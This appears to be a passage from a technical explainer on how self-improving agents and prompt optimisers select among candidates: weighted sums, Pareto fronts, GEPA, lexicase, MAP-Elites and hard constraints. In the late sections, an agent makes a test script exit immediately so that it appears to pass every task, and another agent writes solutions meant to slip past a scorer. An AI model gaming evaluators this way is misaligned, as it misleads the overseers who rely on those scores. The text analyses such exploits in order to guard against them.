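The simplest approach subtracts a penalty for cost and another for lost tasks:

score = tasks solved − a × cost − b × old tasks lost

Here a is the number of points deducted per dollar, and b is the number deducted per percentage point of old tasks lost. The winner depends on both:

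| a | b | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 57.2 | 55.4 | 54.1 | A |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50.0 | 53.0 | 50.5 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 48.2 | 49.4 | 54.1 | C |

When a developer combines several criteria using fixed weights, the system is again selecting on a single score, as SICA does with accuracy, cost and speed. An exploit that improves any one criterion raises the total.

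Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends starting with a weighted sum and avoiding ratios, which are numerically unstable. Dividing tasks solved by cost, for example, would favour an agent that gives up almost immediately. If it solved 1% of tasks at $0.001 each, its ratio would be ten times B's.

A weighted sum cannot select some balanced candidates. Suppose three agents score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two criteria. With weights that add up to 1, the third agent always gets 4, while one of the other two gets at least 5.

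### Pareto dominance

Pareto dominance compares candidates without weights. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *MOAE*, give the standard definition. Let uⱼ(x) be candidate x's result on criterion j, with signs reversed where necessary so that higher is always better. Then x dominates y if

uⱼ(x) ≥ uⱼ(y) for every j, and uⱼ(x) > uⱼ(y) for at least one j

None of the three coding agents dominates another, because A solves the most tasks, B is the cheapest and C loses none of the old tasks. But C dominates a fourth candidate, D, which solves 54% of tasks at $0.95 each and loses 2% of the old ones. The undominated candidates form the Pareto front. A Pareto rule can discard D but cannot choose among A, B and C.

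Small measurement errors can change the front. D would have joined it if its measured cost had been $0.89, and that six-cent difference may be well within the normal variation between runs.

### Choosing parents task by task

The criteria can also be individual tasks. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, use this idea to improve the prompts of a system whose model weights stay fixed. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, works as follows:

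1. For each validation task, find the best score so far and every candidate that achieved it.
2. Set aside candidates that another candidate dominates.
3. Draw a parent at random, with odds proportional to the number of tasks on which it has the best score, including ties.
4. Run the parent on a few separate feedback tasks. A language model reads the logs and rewrites one of the parent's prompts.
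5. If the new version does better on those feedback tasks, test it on all the validation tasks and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that step 2 affects only the choice of parents, so dominated candidates stay in the pool.

Lexicase selection comes from genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection. It puts the tasks in random order and keeps only the candidates with the best result on the first task. Among those, it keeps the best on the second task, and so on until one candidate is left. If several are still tied after the last task, it picks one at random.

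Here is how both methods would choose among four prompts tested on six tasks:

| Prompt | Tasks solved | GEPA: chance of selection | Lexicase: chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50.0% | 55.6% |
| Q | 1, 2, 5 | 37.5% | 27.8% |
| R | 1, 2, 3 | 0% | 0% |
| S | 6 | 12.5% | 16.7% |

A greedy rule would always choose prompt P. Neither method ever chooses R, because P solves every task R solves and one more. S has the lowest average but can still be chosen because it is the only prompt that solves task 6. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) notes that GEPA can preserve such specialists.

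Both methods can overlook a good generalist. If scores are graded rather than pass or fail, a candidate that comes a close second on every task may have the highest average and still never become a parent.

They can also reward luck. Suppose a useless candidate has a 3% chance of solving each of 20 hard validation tasks. It has a 46% chance of solving at least one, and may then be the only candidate to have solved that task.

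### Comparisons with a single score

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's parent selection by replacing it with each of two single-score rules and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The greedy rule always modified the prompt with the highest average score, while beam search worked from the top four. The table shows test scores with the Qwen3 8B model on benchmarks for question answering, following instructions, checking claims and protecting private information.

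| Parent selection | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Greedy | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 54.9 |
| Beam search | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |

GEPA gained about twice as much as the greedy rule. In one search that Agrawal and colleagues traced, the greedy rule found a successful strategy early and used the rest of its budget trying to refine it.

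The final choice still depends on one score, so the winner's curse applies. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps on Locally Served Reasoning* (2026) points out that GEPA assumes validation gains are informative about unseen examples.

*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) reports that lexicase selection outperformed tournament selection on two suites of programming problems. Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and picks the one with the best overall score.

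In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) evolved formulas to fit numerical data and compared tournament selection with ε-lexicase, a version of lexicase selection that also keeps candidates close to the best on each example. On two of three artificial problems, tournament selection did significantly worse when every generation used all the training examples. When each generation used only 10% of them, the two methods did equally well, and tournament selection was much faster.

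The smaller samples also made the population more varied under tournament selection. Changing the examples lets different candidates win in different generations, so some of lexicase's advantage may come from varying the test. The benefit depended on the problem, however, and on the smallest version of the third problem both methods did better with all the examples.

### MAP-Elites and other diversity archives

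Some archives preserve variety that has nothing to do with quality. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, give the example of finding the fastest robot for every combination of height and weight. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, has four steps:

1. Divide height and weight into bands to form a grid.
2. Generate random designs and keep the fastest one in each cell.
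3. Pick an occupied cell at random and alter a copy of its design.
4. Measure the new design, which takes its cell if the cell is empty or the occupant is slower, as in OpenEvolve.

The algorithm repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out. It doesn't need to rank tall robots against short ones, and it can keep designs that a Pareto rule would discard. For example, if the grid grouped coding agents by their main tool, it would keep D as the only agent built around a debugger, even though C dominates it.

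Novelty Search, an earlier method, ignores performance and selects only for behaviour unlike what the search has already found. Mouret and Clune note that this can work better than selecting for performance when the route to a good solution passes through bad ones, but that it works less well when there are very many possible behaviours.

Filling a grid takes many tests. A grid with three features and ten bands for each has 1,000 cells. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's estimated cost of $350 per agent, testing one agent per cell would cost $350,000. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018), Vassiliades and Mouret also name the number of evaluations as the method's weakness. Mouret and Clune reported that MAP-Elites often found a better overall solution than standard searches, but they described their experiments as preliminary and planned to redo them.

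### AlphaEvolve's experience

AlphaEvolve, whose database draws on MAP-Elites, can optimise several metrics at once. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, found that this often improves results even when the user cares about only one metric. They suggest that programs that do well on different metrics tend to work differently, so showing the language model a mixture may lead to more varied ideas.

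Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization* advises using no more than three to five metrics. With too many, almost every program is best at something, and the search spends most of its time on trivial or noisy metrics. The guide also warns that giving AlphaEvolve separate scores for five benchmarks can cause overfitting to some of them, and reports that giving it only their sum led to better results on unseen benchmarks.

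GEPA succeeds with a separate score for every task, despite that warning. It uses those scores only to choose parents and picks its final prompt by the average score across tasks, which may limit the damage from overfitting to a few tasks.

Some metrics are more useful when the search does not optimise them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The paper recommends tracking extra metrics that AlphaEvolve does not optimise. If those metrics lag behind the optimised ones, the developer can look for the cause before starting a longer run. The paper's evolved probes improved less on the test data than the search results had suggested.

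### A Pareto archive against an equal-weight sum

Jiang and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their system, MOAE, runs an agent on a request, revises the agent's instructions and tries again. It scores each attempt on task performance, safety risk and the quality of the steps taken, and keeps the undominated attempts. A second search added the three measures with equal weight and kept a revision only if it raised the total. Both searches made seven attempts at each of 180 travel-planning requests and used the same rule to choose the final answer.

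| Model | Task score: weighted sum | Task score: MOAE | Safety risk: weighted sum | Safety risk: MOAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.546 | 0.585 | 0.391 | 0.400 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.792 | 0.844 | 0.207 | 0.208 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.643 | 0.726 | 0.280 | 0.179 |

MOAE had better task scores than the weighted sum with all three models, but the archive may account for little of the difference. With Gemma, MOAE scored 0.052 higher, and removing the archive lowered its score by only 0.009, so most of the lead must come from other differences between the methods, such as how they choose what to revise. Jiang and colleagues tested only one set of weights and don't claim that MOAE would beat every other set.

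### Hard constraints beside a main score

A hard constraint sets a limit on a secondary criterion instead of giving it a weight. With limits of $1 per task and 5% of old tasks lost, B is the best acceptable candidate in the first table. If the limit on lost tasks is 2% instead, C is the best acceptable candidate.

Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, applies constraints to a research agent that can edit its own prompts, tools and stored lessons. Code that the agent cannot change enforces these rules:

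- An edit may change at most 12 files, all of them in the part that the agent is allowed to modify.
- The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, may not fall by more than 0.03 on either of two task splits.
- The cost may be at most 1.5 times the incumbent's.
- A gain above 0.3 goes to a person for review before the system can adopt the change.

One split has three programming tasks and the other has two held-out ones. The review rule, like the score trigger proposed in *SpecBench*, can catch a sudden jump but not a gradual exploit.

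So far the system has tested only one candidate this way. The candidate added four lessons drawn from 16 earlier runs, such as checking which methods previous runs had tried. The score rose from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first split and stayed at 1.000 on the held-out split. But the candidate cost $5.50, 2.02 times the incumbent's $2.72, so the system rejected it.

Ganesan notes that the gain was within the noise, because each task had only one run, and that a person should decide whether to pay double for it. All the discoveries in the paper came from the original version of the agent, so they are not evidence of self-improvement. The held-out split could not have shown a gain because the incumbent already had a perfect score on it.

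As with SEAL, limits measured from the incumbent can drift. Five accepted changes that each raised the cost by half would make the agent 7.6 times as expensive. A second set of limits measured from the original version would prevent this.

### Protecting tasks the agent already solves

Cai and colleagues work out how much an agent must gain on failed tasks to make up for possible losses elsewhere. Let Z be the incumbent's failure rate and L the change in the overall score that comes from tasks it fails. Let D be the average size of the change, up or down, on the tasks it solves. Then

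V(candidate) − V(incumbent) ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D

If a rule caps D at δ, every candidate with L > (1 − Z) × δ is a real improvement. If an incumbent solves 80% of its tasks and δ is five percentage points, fixes to failed tasks must add more than four of a possible 20 points to the overall score to guarantee a real improvement. A task that the incumbent solves in 70% of runs counts as 70% solved and 30% failed.

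This condition becomes impossible to meet when the incumbent's score is nearly perfect. If the incumbent solves 96% of its tasks, fixes can add at most four points, but the rule requires more than 4.8. With pass-or-fail scoring, the condition can't be met once the incumbent scores above about 95.2%, and measurement error lowers that limit further.

The rule hits this ceiling because it assumes that every candidate does the maximum permitted damage. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that uses each candidate's measured losses. An agent at 96% could then adopt a candidate that fixes a few tasks and breaks none, if there is enough test data to show this.

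No rule can avoid the need for more data. In the worst case, the average number of candidate runs needed is at least

Z / (10u)

where u is the incumbent's distance from a perfect score. This applies to any rule that adopts an improvement at least half the time and a useless or harmful change at most one time in eight. The gap u can be smaller than Z because failed tasks may earn partial credit. With Z at 20% and a gap of one point, the formula gives only two runs, so it is a very weak minimum. But the minimum rises to 200 runs when the gap is a hundredth of a point, and it keeps rising as the gap shrinks.

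A limit on the average change can also allow severe damage to a small group of tasks. If solved tasks may change by five points on average, a group that makes up 10% of them could lose 50 points. A group that makes up 5% could lose everything, much as two types of GAIA2 task did after the patch described earlier. Cai and colleagues suggest limiting the average change among the worst-affected share of tasks. This protects every group at least as large as that share, but can take about ten times as much data for groups as small as 10%.

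A further test measured how often a strict acceptance rule recognises good candidates. Language models proposed 288 changes to a harness for data-science problems. To qualify, a change had to add at least five points through failed tasks and alter results on solved tasks by no more than 50 points on average. In repeated tests on separate tasks, about a third of the proposals appeared to qualify. The acceptance rule, which had only 48 validation tasks in each setting, accepted two proposals.

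One rejected change improved the overall score by at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks, with 95% confidence. But a qualifying change was not necessarily an improvement, because a 50-point limit allows losses much larger than the required gain.

### When several criteria stop an exploit

Suppose another candidate, E, makes the test script exit immediately. It appears to solve 100% of the tasks at $0.05 each and to lose none of the old ones, so it dominates A, B and C. Using three criteria doesn't prevent this, because the same faulty evaluator measures both new and old tasks, and E costs little to run because it does no work.

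Now suppose a separate evaluator, which the agent cannot alter, checks the old tasks and finds that E has lost all of them. A 5% limit on lost tasks would reject E. A Pareto archive would keep E as a possible parent because it still has the best score and the lowest cost. An exploit can therefore stay on a Pareto front by gaming one criterion, even though violating any hard limit would get it rejected.

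Separate checks can miss the same error. In one of Ganesan's experiments, an agent chose a problem about sorting networks, which put numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons. The goal was to use fewer comparisons, but the agent set the scoring range backwards, so networks with more comparisons scored higher.

The scoring program gave the expected counts for three valid networks and rejected five invalid entries. It also rejected all 23 invalid solutions that a second agent had written to get past it. A third agent independently confirmed that the final network worked. These checks tested only whether a network was valid, not whether a better network scored higher. The mistake did no visible harm, because the search ended with the same record network it had started from.

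Separate averages can also hide how often an agent meets several criteria on the same task. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes combining a harness evolved to complete tasks with one evolved for safety. The combination completed 60.0% of the tasks and was safe on 60.0%, but did both on only 53.3%. A harness evolved only to complete tasks did both on 56.7%. If an agent must be both useful and safe, the evaluator should count the tasks it completes safely.

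### The price of more criteria

Adding criteria makes Pareto selection weaker. If 100 candidates have independent random scores on each criterion, the expected number on the front is:

| Criteria | Undominated candidates out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 5 | 44 |
| 10 | 94 |

With ten criteria, the rule discards only six candidates, even though all the scores are random. Scores on real criteria often rise and fall together, which makes the front smaller, but the table helps explain why Google Cloud advises using only a few. GEPA can use many more criteria because it also counts how many tasks each candidate leads on. A candidate that leads on one task out of 100 stays eligible but rarely becomes a parent.

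Hard constraints have the opposite problem. If a change is harmless and each of ten independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one check rejects the change is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Lowering each check's false-alarm rate to 0.5% brings the total down to about 5%, but each check then needs more data to detect the same amount of harm. A developer with a small evaluation set may therefore do better with three well-measured limits than with ten noisy ones.

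### Choosing what to deploy

A search can keep A, B and C, but the developer usually has to deploy one of them. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with Gemma, picking the safest attempt for each request reduced the risk score to 0.063, but the task score was 0.650, below the unmodified agent's 0.748. Picking the attempt that performed the task best raised the task score to 0.871, with a risk score of 0.247.

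The final rule excluded any attempt that was worse than the first one on task performance or safety. It ranked the others by the quality of their steps, then used safety and task performance to break ties. The result was a task score of 0.844 and a risk of 0.208. Another developer could apply different limits to the same attempts without repeating the search. Changing the weights in a weighted-sum search, by contrast, generally means running it again.

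Choosing limits, like choosing weights, is still a judgement about what matters. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve needed months of trial and error to find constraints and rewards that led to valid solutions. A developer who sets the limits after seeing the results can choose them to favour a particular candidate. Setting them beforehand prevents this, but the final measurement still needs tasks that played no part in the choice.
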